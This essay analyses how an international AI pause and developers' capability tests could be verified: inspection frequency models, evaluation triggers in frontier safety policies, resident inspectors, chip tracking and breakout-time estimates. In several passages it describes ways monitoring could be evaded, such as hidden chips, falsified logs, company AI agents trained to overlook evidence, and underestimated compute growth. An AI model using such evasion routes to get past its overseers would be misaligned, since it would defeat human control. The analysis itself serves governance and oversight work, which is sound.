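A stricter standard would require a higher rate of findings than the countries would accept. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, m would have to be ln(20) / 12, or about 0.25 findings a month. That would cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. The 90% standard from the previous section would need 0.19 findings a month, also far above the limit. Even at the highest cost both countries would accept, a secret advance would still succeed about half the time.

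If, for illustration, visits come at random and each has an even chance of catching a breach, these rates mean one visit about every 16 months on average for deterrence and one every two months for the 5% standard. The deterrence schedule works only if the dates are random. If inspectors came exactly every 16 months, a violator could start right after one visit and finish four months before the next.

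### A window that shrinks during the pause

The countries stop developing more capable AI during the pause, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

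The table shows how this affects the agreement. The final column continues the illustration with random visits that each have a 50% chance of catching a breach. That column is not from Gan.

| Month of the pause | Detection window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Average time between visits (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 15.7 |
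| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 11.2 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 7.5 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile when its payoff falls below 1.0, the payoff each country would get from racing. This happens when the window drops below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the monitoring would be so burdensome that each country would do better by racing.

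An inspection interval that suits the start of a pause may therefore be too long a year later. In Gan's example, a follower starts cheating in month 12. If inspectors find out ten months later, they would meet a one-year detection standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. The agreement could set a stricter standard each year or schedule an earlier end to the pause. It could also limit chip production, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Gan's model takes compute growth as given, but slower growth would make the window shrink more slowly.

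### What moves the end date

The date of month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs. Gan changes them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| No change | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
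| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |
| The countries match in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | month 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring protects almost all of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. The original example optimistically assumes that a country can restart immediately. Each month of delay in restarting ends the agreement about four months sooner.

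The results are most discouraging for near-equal rivals. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Most of its progress would come from its own research, which, unlike diffusion, does not fade as the gap closes. Deterring such a follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

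If the countries are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. Inspectors then have time to catch it only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Gan finds that a pause can last about a year if a lead becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, but can't start if six months is enough.

Matched safety research extends the agreement without slowing the follower down. It makes the pause safer, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase adds more than six months to the agreement, provided that checking the safety research doesn't cost too much.

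### How far to trust the result

Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control. These values affect the results considerably. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4 and nothing else changed, ξ would rise from 0.38 to 0.69, and deterrence would require a 50% chance of timely detection instead of 32%. The agreement would end around month 11. A government that cares a great deal about winning would be much harder to deter, and its rivals may not know how much it cares.

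The cost of monitoring is also a guess and covers only resources. Gan mentions Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a country's security. If inspectors who count chips also learn where to aim an attack, the true cost might be well above 27 per unit, and no agreement starts at twice that figure.

Another assumption is that the follower wins a strategic advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. Gan's own simulation gives a reason to doubt this. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. Cheating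 benefits the follower in this case only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as carry out a military or cyber operation.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. It is believable only if the leader would prefer an open race to waiting after discovering a breach. The leader does prefer a race in the example, where racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. But in the scenario that Gan's simulation follows, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. After allowing for that risk, the leader's half share of strategic control is worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra 0.6 it would cost to restart development. The leader would rather let the follower go ahead, and inspections won't deter a follower who knows this, however frequent they are.

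Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart one becomes more credible. In Gan's simulation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, leaving the agreement unprotected until then, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Other penalties, such as sanctions, might be easier to believe than a threat to restart a dangerous race.

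Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Avenhaus and Krieger concluded that planners of nuclear inspections can ignore false alarms, because they expect these errors to shift the best inspection dates only slightly. But a false alarm during an AI pause could set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Inspectors would probably want to check their evidence first, which takes time that Gan's model doesn't subtract from the window. Even with perfect findings and enough monitoring, the model has a second stable outcome in which both countries cheat because each expects the other to.

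The most serious objection is that 68% of secret advances would succeed. Supporters of deterrence can reply that this hardly matters, because a country that understands the odds won't try. But at the minimum rate of monitoring, a country expects to do equally well by complying or cheating, so slightly overestimating its chances could lead it to cheat, and leaders do misjudge risks. A faction or a company might also act without its government's approval.

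Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone cheats regardless of the odds of being caught. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, the chance of a successful breakout is then 6.8%. A country might accept that risk if it could later reverse the breach. If one success could be catastrophic, 6.8% is a very high risk. Reducing it to 0.5% would require enough monitoring to produce 0.25 findings a month, which neither country in Gan's example would pay for.

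## The case for testing after a set amount of progress or a fixed period

AI developers and legislators have mostly planned for the risk that a developer following the rules will train a dangerous model before anyone notices what it can do. They therefore schedule tests after a set amount of progress, a set number of months, or both. Matching inspections to breakout time and inspecting to deter cheating, by contrast, both assume that someone will break a rule on purpose.

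### The first triggers

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter security and release rules at each higher level. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model approached a new level before that level's safeguards were ready.

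Anthropic would evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also evaluate them every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without another large training run.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind planned, in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* from May 2024, to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out that this was an aim, not a commitment.

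If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a trigger set at an m-fold increase fires every 12 × ln m / ln g months. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical growth rates.

| Trigger | First used by | Months between tests at tenfold growth a year | At sixtyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Fourfold | Anthropic | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Sixfold | Google DeepMind | 9.3 | 5.3 |

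Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a normal year in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together amount to ninefold growth. A year at twice that pace would bring 81-fold growth.

Tests triggered by a set amount of progress come closer together when progress speeds up, without anyone having to revise the schedule. With fixed dates, faster progress means more growth between tests. In six months, effective compute would grow 3.2-fold at the slower rate in the table and 7.7-fold at the faster one.

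### The safety buffer

When a model is tested only at intervals, it may pass a dangerous level of capability before testers notice. Serious evaluations take time, partly because testers have to fine-tune the model first to see the full extent of its abilities, and training may continue in the meantime. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

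In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test. By the next test, effective compute has grown fourfold, and it can grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, since 4 × 1.5 = 6. This is the timing rule from breakout estimates with growth factors in place of days:

growth between tests × growth during analysis and response ≤ safety buffer

The remaining factor of 1.5 takes about two months at tenfold growth a year and 36 days at sixtyfold. Anthropic said in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that a full round of testing, including the decision on what to do, should ideally finish within about a month. That would have taken about half of the remaining time at the slower rate and nearly all of it at the faster one. But a developer, unlike an outside inspector, can stop its own training run the same day.

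Progress also comes in jumps, which can shorten the remaining time. Suppose a company's last model fell just short of the alarm, and the company trains a new one over 100 days with ten times the effective compute. If capability keeps pace with the computation spent so far, the fourfold test comes on day 40 and the model reaches the dangerous level on day 60. The evaluators then have 20 days, although the company's growth over the whole year may look moderate. Anthropic warned that capability may not rise so evenly during a run, which makes tests in the middle of training harder to interpret.

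Google DeepMind promised a buffer at least as large as the interval between its tests. It would design its alarms to go off before a model was within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level, where the model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A buffer of exactly sixfold would leave no time for analysis, because a model could reach the critical level just as the next test began. Google DeepMind would then have to pause training during each test or set the alarms earlier.

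Both buffers are sized on the assumption that one test is enough to notice the danger. If evaluators miss it, Anthropic's next test comes after another fourfold increase, far beyond the buffer. Testing after every doubling would fit two tests into the same buffer and still leave the factor of 1.5, since 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. In 2023 Anthropic suggested this interval for models at higher safety levels, where mistakes would be more serious.

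### What the developers dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar period from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the company's changelog, quarterly deadlines had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic also said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

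The first reason is sound if longer preparation makes the tests much better. If each quarterly test had an independent 50% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, a single half-yearly test would need a 75% chance to match two quarterly ones, and it would often reveal the ability three months later. Anthropic's changelog contains no figures for this comparison.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Under the July 2026 version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. The 30 days start only once the company has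 made that determination, so this deadline doesn't limit how long it may take to make it.

When Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite, it gave no specific reason for dropping the fourfold trigger, but it said that preset capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end, so a more frequent trigger would only start more studies that finish too late.

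Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases the timing of tests on releases and measured changes in ability, rather than on a fixed multiple of effective compute or a fixed number of months. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It checks later versions after post-training and repeats the full assessment if a gain in ability could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. It may test more often if progress makes its safety buffer too small, which is close to scheduling by breakout time, though it has not published an estimate of that time.

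OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025. The second version of its Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models, to agents much more capable than earlier ones, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. OpenAI also planned to rely more on automated tests, which it can run more often.

Rules about timing remain common, though most no longer include specific numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers, nine of which specify when or how often they test their models.

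Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause after an alarm. Its 2023 policy required the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Under the 2026 policy, it commits to a delay only when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. An early warning is much less useful if the developer may carry on training.

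### Fixed periods in law

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers whose models pose systemic risk must complete a full risk assessment before release. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's abilities have not changed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training computation or the stage of development. They also review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

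California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with what California and the EU code expect. Anthropic's range of three to six months happens to span the two legal periods. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

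None of the drafters seems to have based a period on how fast capability could change. California also allows another reasonable schedule, which suggests that three months is a convenient default. The developers didn't base their own calendar periods on the speed of capability change either. Anthropic chose six months over three because of its staff's workload, and it counted post-training in months because it had no better measure.

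Yearly audits alone would certainly be too infrequent to prevent a dangerous model. At the rates used above, effective compute would grow tenfold or sixtyfold in a year, exceeding Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. But a yearly audit can still show whether the developer ran its own, more frequent tests and reported the results honestly. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a similar outside review, which covers whether it followed its main procedures but not whether its models are safe.

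### Why simple rules appeal

Anyone can see whether a company published a report by the due date. A trigger based on raw training computation is nearly as easy to check, if auditors can read the data centre's records. A breakout estimate is much easier to dispute, because it requires assumptions about hidden chips, stolen models and a violator's skill. Regulators can enforce a six-month deadline even if they disagree about all of these assumptions.

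Predictable dates also let a company hire evaluators, reserve computing time and prepare the tests. Surprise matters less here than in inspections meant to catch cheating, because an honest developer has nothing to hide and will probably produce better tests with time to prepare.

Developers can reduce the work of testing by doing it in stages. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment and ran the full evaluation only if the model's effective compute had grown fourfold, six months of post-training improvements had accumulated, or the official responsible for the policy asked for one. If a full evaluation put a model just below a dangerous level, that official could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were in place.

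A developer that tests after a set amount of progress and wants a safety buffer still has to estimate how much progress separates the warning threshold from the dangerous level. Anthropic gave up making that estimate in 2024. Testing on fixed dates doesn't require it, but a model could reach the dangerous level before the next test.

### Who measures the progress

Developers estimate effective compute themselves. In 2023, Anthropic planned to infer it from changes in performance, such as how well a model predicts text in a test set. By 2025, the company intended to combine results from several datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question.

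Small errors can prevent the trigger from prompting a test. Suppose a developer triples its training computation while its algorithms become three times more efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If the developer estimates the algorithmic gain at only 1.3-fold, it records 3.9-fold growth and runs no test, although the true growth has exceeded the sixfold buffer.

The developer may also prefer a low estimate. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite partly by the perverse incentives in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have meant costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The same incentive applies when a measurement determines when to test.

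Regulators could respond by adding a trigger based on raw computation, which auditors can verify, and a calendar deadline in case both measures miss something. The developer would test at whichever came first. Raw computation doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, so the calendar deadline would have to be fairly short. Outside auditors could also check the estimate itself if they had access to the models and training records, but that access is still limited. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new reports rely largely on what the company says about itself, and that independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

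### Gains that no trigger counts

Post-training can raise a model's ability while adding very little computation. In its first policy, Anthropic classed a model as level 3 if post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training could bring it to that level. That post-training would increase total computation by about 1%, so a rule that requires testing after a fourfold increase in computation would not lead to a new test.

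The developer can partly solve this by applying the best available post-training before each test, as Anthropic intended to do, so that the result shows what the model could do with current methods. Anthropic added the calendar rule because the result can't account for methods invented after the test. Extending the interval from three months to six therefore weakened the main protection against gains from new methods.

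Google DeepMind's checks after each post-training run seem better suited to the problem, because they follow training that could make the model more capable. But the company can run them only on its own versions. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, other people can continue the post-training without telling anyone. Retesting an old model at fixed dates with new methods would at least reveal that these people could now do more harm with it.

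### Developers who do not report

A testing schedule does not reveal a training run that a developer keeps secret. A government that trains a prohibited model in an undeclared data centre will not report a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a company determined to cheat can leave the run out of its records.

Supporters can reply that these rules were never meant to catch such people, and that an accidental crossing by an open developer is dangerous in itself. This is a good argument for having the rules, but not for relying on them to enforce a treaty. Inside a company, the rules may also help with deliberate breaches. A frontier training run involves many employees, and they can check a written schedule to see which tests should have taken place. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and has promised to protect them from retaliation. Employees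 of a secret state programme are unlikely to have similar protection.

Inspectors also need test results from declared models to estimate breakout time, since a secret project could start from one of those models. If the latest results are six months old, the project may start much closer to the prohibited capability than the inspectors think.

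## The case for continuous monitoring

Any schedule of visits or tests leaves gaps in which a model's abilities can change unseen. Some authors think AI changes too fast, or too unpredictably, for more frequent checks to solve this. By Shavit's figures, an owner of 100,000 leading chips could finish a large forbidden training run in little more than a day. Permanent on-site inspectors, or instruments that continuously record what the chips do, would remove the need to guess when such a run might start.

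Continuous monitoring removes the wait for the next visit. In the earlier example with a breakout time of 180 days, that wait took 90 days, and analysis and response took the rest. If monitors noticed every breach at once, the parties could accept a breakout time of only 90 days. But monitors who are always present still have to pick out the breach among thousands of legitimate computing jobs. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day, they need 45 days to reach 90% confidence, so breakout has to take at least 135 days. At 2% a day they need 114 days, which is worse than visiting every 22.5 days under the example's assumptions.

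### Inspectors inside the company

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the United States and China station inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The two researchers, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, call this whole-lab inspection. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could also read, but not alter, the companies' code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip activity.

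The scheme needs little new equipment because the companies already collect most of the evidence. According to Choussat and Khoja, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would get read-only accounts on these systems. They could also question employees, examine the hardware, and use AI agents to search the records for anything a person should review.

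An unapproved training run would probably be the easiest breach to find, since it occupies many chips and shows up in the job logs. An agreement might also forbid companies from letting AI systems develop their successors on their own. Inspectors enforcing that ban would start with the jobs that use the most computation and check whether they serve research into more capable models. They would track how much computing power a company uses to run its models internally and how long its agents work without supervision. They could also check that no AI system starts a training run or approves a release.

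Resident inspectors are particularly useful for monitoring post-training because they could open the datasets to see which skills the company is training, such as coding or medical diagnosis, and test the model before and after. An agreement could then permit post-training for safety or medicine and restrict it for other purposes. Inspectors couldn't tell these uses apart by counting chips.

Choussat and Khoja do not estimate how likely inspectors would be to notice any of these breaches, or how soon. They compare a secret training run to a plane trying to take off without air traffic control spotting it. The comparison suits a run on tens of thousands of chips, but less well a few days of post-training, which may look like hundreds of other jobs in the logs.

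### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how much confidence outsiders can place in the findings. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification that can withstand attempts to deceive the auditors.

| Level | How auditors work | What they can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
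| 1 | For a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | With more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Taking still less for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
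| 4 | Through continuous verification | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Rivals who expect each other to cheat would want level 4. Brundage and colleagues think that neither the technology nor the organisations for levels 3 and 4 exist yet, while Choussat and Khoja say that whole-lab inspection needs no new inventions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because level 4 auditors would have to rule out significant deception about any safety or security matter they examine, but whole-lab inspectors would mostly look for activities that use many chips. Governments could also compel access that a private auditor has to negotiate. For small breaches, such as a short burst of post-training, Brundage and colleagues' more cautious assessment seems right.

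Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They would reserve continuous, automated monitoring for what changes fastest, such as how a model responds to outside software. Auditors would conduct further reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse once they no longer held. A finding about a model's behaviour might therefore expire the day the developer retrained the model, even if the next full audit was months away.

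Two companies have promised a voluntary form of resident oversight. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. In early October both promises were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. How useful they are will depend largely on whether the evaluators can follow training as it happens and report a problem without the company's permission. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, although its withdrawal would at least warn outsiders.

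### Plan A

The scenario Gan used for his model, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, goes further and puts nearly all of the world's AI chips under observation. Published in July 2026, it describes what the group recommends rather than what it expects. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the two governments would begin with the chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, so the governments can order them to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help to locate the rest. The governments then move the chips to licensed sites that both sides may inspect.

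Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, described two kinds of data centre to Lawfare, an American legal publication, in August 2026. Companies would do all new research and training in transparent data centres, where auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure the operators logged and published everything. Other data centres would only process customers' queries and would stay private, but their hardware would make training extremely inefficient.

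Limiting the connections between groups of chips would slow training while still letting the chips serve customers. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte, which takes more than a day to send at 10 megabytes per second. Customers' questions and the model's answers are tiny by comparison. The limit wouldn't rule out training, however, because some newer training methods exchange compressed updates only occasionally.

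Plan A therefore adds recorders that would copy the data entering and leaving the machines, and a separate server that would repeat a random sample of the computations to confirm that they came from an approved model. Operators would also periodically erase the machines' memory so that a secret training run could not build up progress there.

AI would continue to improve under this regime, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The pause would last as long as that took.

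### The chips that Plan A would miss

The AI Futures Project allows for inspectors missing some chips. Its supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The supplement gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Introducing Plan A* rounds this to 1.5% hidden and 98.5% tracked, and reports that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

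In the scenario's branch about such a project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. In the interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo roughly guessed that research with a tenth of the computing power would go about a third as fast. By that estimate, a project with one two-hundredth of the world's computing power for AI research would take about 12 years to do a year's work at full speed.

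That last calculation is only an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. If the project had 1.4% of the world's total, the same rule would give about five and a half years. A project that started in 2030 would then finish in the mid-2030s, long before the pause was due to end. Plan A would therefore need to catch a project of that size, because it could not rely on the project being slow.

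The AI Futures Project thinks the other side would very likely discover a covert project with 500,000 chips even without new technology. It is more confident about the end of its scenario, because by 2040 better lie detectors and methods of verifying computation have convinced both sides that no covert project exists. Those advances cannot help much in the first years of an agreement.

Publishing all research helps a covert project, because its staff can read the results too. The AI Futures Project proposes withholding new algorithms and letting capability grow mainly through additional chips, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to hidden sites. But a larger stock of declared chips would shorten breakout time if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, this growth in chips eventually makes the pause unsustainable.

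### Exposed secrets

Inspectors who can read a company's code and messages will learn how it builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because these secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Spies can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can attack the company's software or its hardware suppliers. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway.

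This is a reasonable answer to a company worried about competitors, although stolen fragments are worth less than an organised view of the whole operation. It is less reassuring about breakout time, because a government whose inspectors bring home the other side's best methods can start a secret project from a more advanced position. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested that Chinese officials and researchers should be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if a laboratory then found an extremely efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret.

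Security secrets are a separate problem. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections for intelligence gathering. Brundage and colleagues would protect sensitive material by showing it only to a few auditors, on site and under a non-disclosure agreement, or by having an AI system summarise it. The first method works for private auditors, whom a company can sue, but offers little protection against inspectors employed by a rival government.

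### Misled or captured inspectors

Resident inspectors depend on their hosts for much of what they see. With its government's help, a company could falsify logs before the inspectors read them, or give a forbidden project a harmless name. Inspectors can compare the logs with the site's electricity use and with what employees tell them, but employees of a state-backed project may have been told what to say. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could search the records with either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. Outside agents seem much safer, since a company intent on cheating could train its own to overlook the evidence.

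Monitoring instruments would reduce this dependence, but they are not ready. Alexander estimates that the equipment for Plan A is one to two years away. Friedman is less optimistic and cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they watch. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a government regulator consists of a few people who may lack expertise and whom a company might buy or capture. This is one reason he favors publishing all training activity, since outside researchers could then notice what a friendly regulator ignored. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Inspectors from a rival country are harder to capture because their government wants to hear about breaches,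 but they are more likely to report an innocent project as a violation.

### Sites that nobody has declared

A resident inspector cannot see what happens in a building the host has not declared. Choussat and Khoja propose covering this gap by tracking chips. Governments would require the leading chip producers to hand over production and sales records, and inspectors would compare the totals with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

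Smuggling shows how incomplete sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power and more than the covert project in Plan A has. The top of the range is over five times the bottom, so even careful analysts cannot say very precisely how many chips were smuggled.

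These figures weaken Plan A less than they might seem to. Even 1.6 million would be 0.8% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario's 2029, which is within the range the AI Futures Project allows for. An agreement would also put auditors in the chip factories, which export controls alone do not. Smuggling is a greater danger to an agreement signed sooner, when the world has fewer chips and the smuggled ones make up a larger share.

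### Acting on what the monitors see

Resident inspectors could shorten analysis time. If a job looked suspicious, they could ask for its code and speak to the engineers the same day, instead of collecting evidence and taking it home. Their presence would not speed up governments, so a violator who finishes before governments agree on a response would succeed even if inspectors watched the whole breach. Whole-lab inspectors could not stop the breach themselves, because their access is read-only.

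Plan A partly addresses this by preparing one response in advance. If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement began. To make this possible, each country might give its rival remote kill switches for its new data centres, or build those data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as a fail-safe that would return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

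The threat does not cover chips at undeclared sites, and someone still has to decide that the evidence justifies carrying it out. The AI Futures Project itself says the plan could fail if regulators remain too deferential to the companies, or if officials approve dangerous systems because they want the project to succeed. In those cases, officials fail to act even though the monitoring works.

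## Estimating breakout time from chips, computation and construction

Even if inspectors are always present at a data centre, they need to know how soon a violator could reach a prohibited capability, because governments have to respond before then. For uranium, the IAEA lists the steps between permitted activity and the prohibited capability, then estimates how long each would take. The same method works for AI. Many of the steps involve chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can measure to some extent.

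### From a list of steps to a number of days

A violator who trains a prohibited model from scratch has to obtain chips, find or build a site for them, and prepare the data and software. Engineers then install and test the machines, do the main training run, and finish the model with post-training. The durations below are hypothetical, except for that of the training run, which is calculated in the next part.

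| Step | Days | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | 180 | Immediately |
| Build or convert a site | 120 | Immediately |
| Prepare data and software | 150 | Immediately |
| Install and test the machines | 30 | When the chips and site are ready |
| Main training run | 289 | When the machines and data are ready |
| Post-training | 30 | After the main run |

These add up to 799 days, but the first three steps can overlap. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order is chips, installation, training and post-training, which takes 529 days. Only steps on that chain affect the total time. Finishing the site in 60 days instead of 120 wouldn't shorten it, because the builders would still have to wait for the chips.

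Breakout time starts with the first forbidden step, and some of the preparation may be legal. Collecting text and writing training software looks like ordinary business, so a patient violator would do it beforehand. A company with a declared data centre also has the chips and the building already, which leaves 289 days of training and 30 of post-training, or 319 in total. If it can start from a permitted model and needs only a tenth of the training computation, breakout takes about 59 days. A cautious inspectorate would plan for the shortest route it can't rule out, but analysis and response took 90 days in the earlier examples, so no inspection schedule would be fast enough for the 59-day route.

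### Calculating the training run

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

training time = computation required / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. Suppose a violator has 10,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days.

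Algorithms may improve in the meantime. Suppose they become g times more efficient each year, and the violator adopts every improvement at once. If the run would take T₀ years without improvements, it now takes

T = ln(1 + T₀ ln g) / ln g

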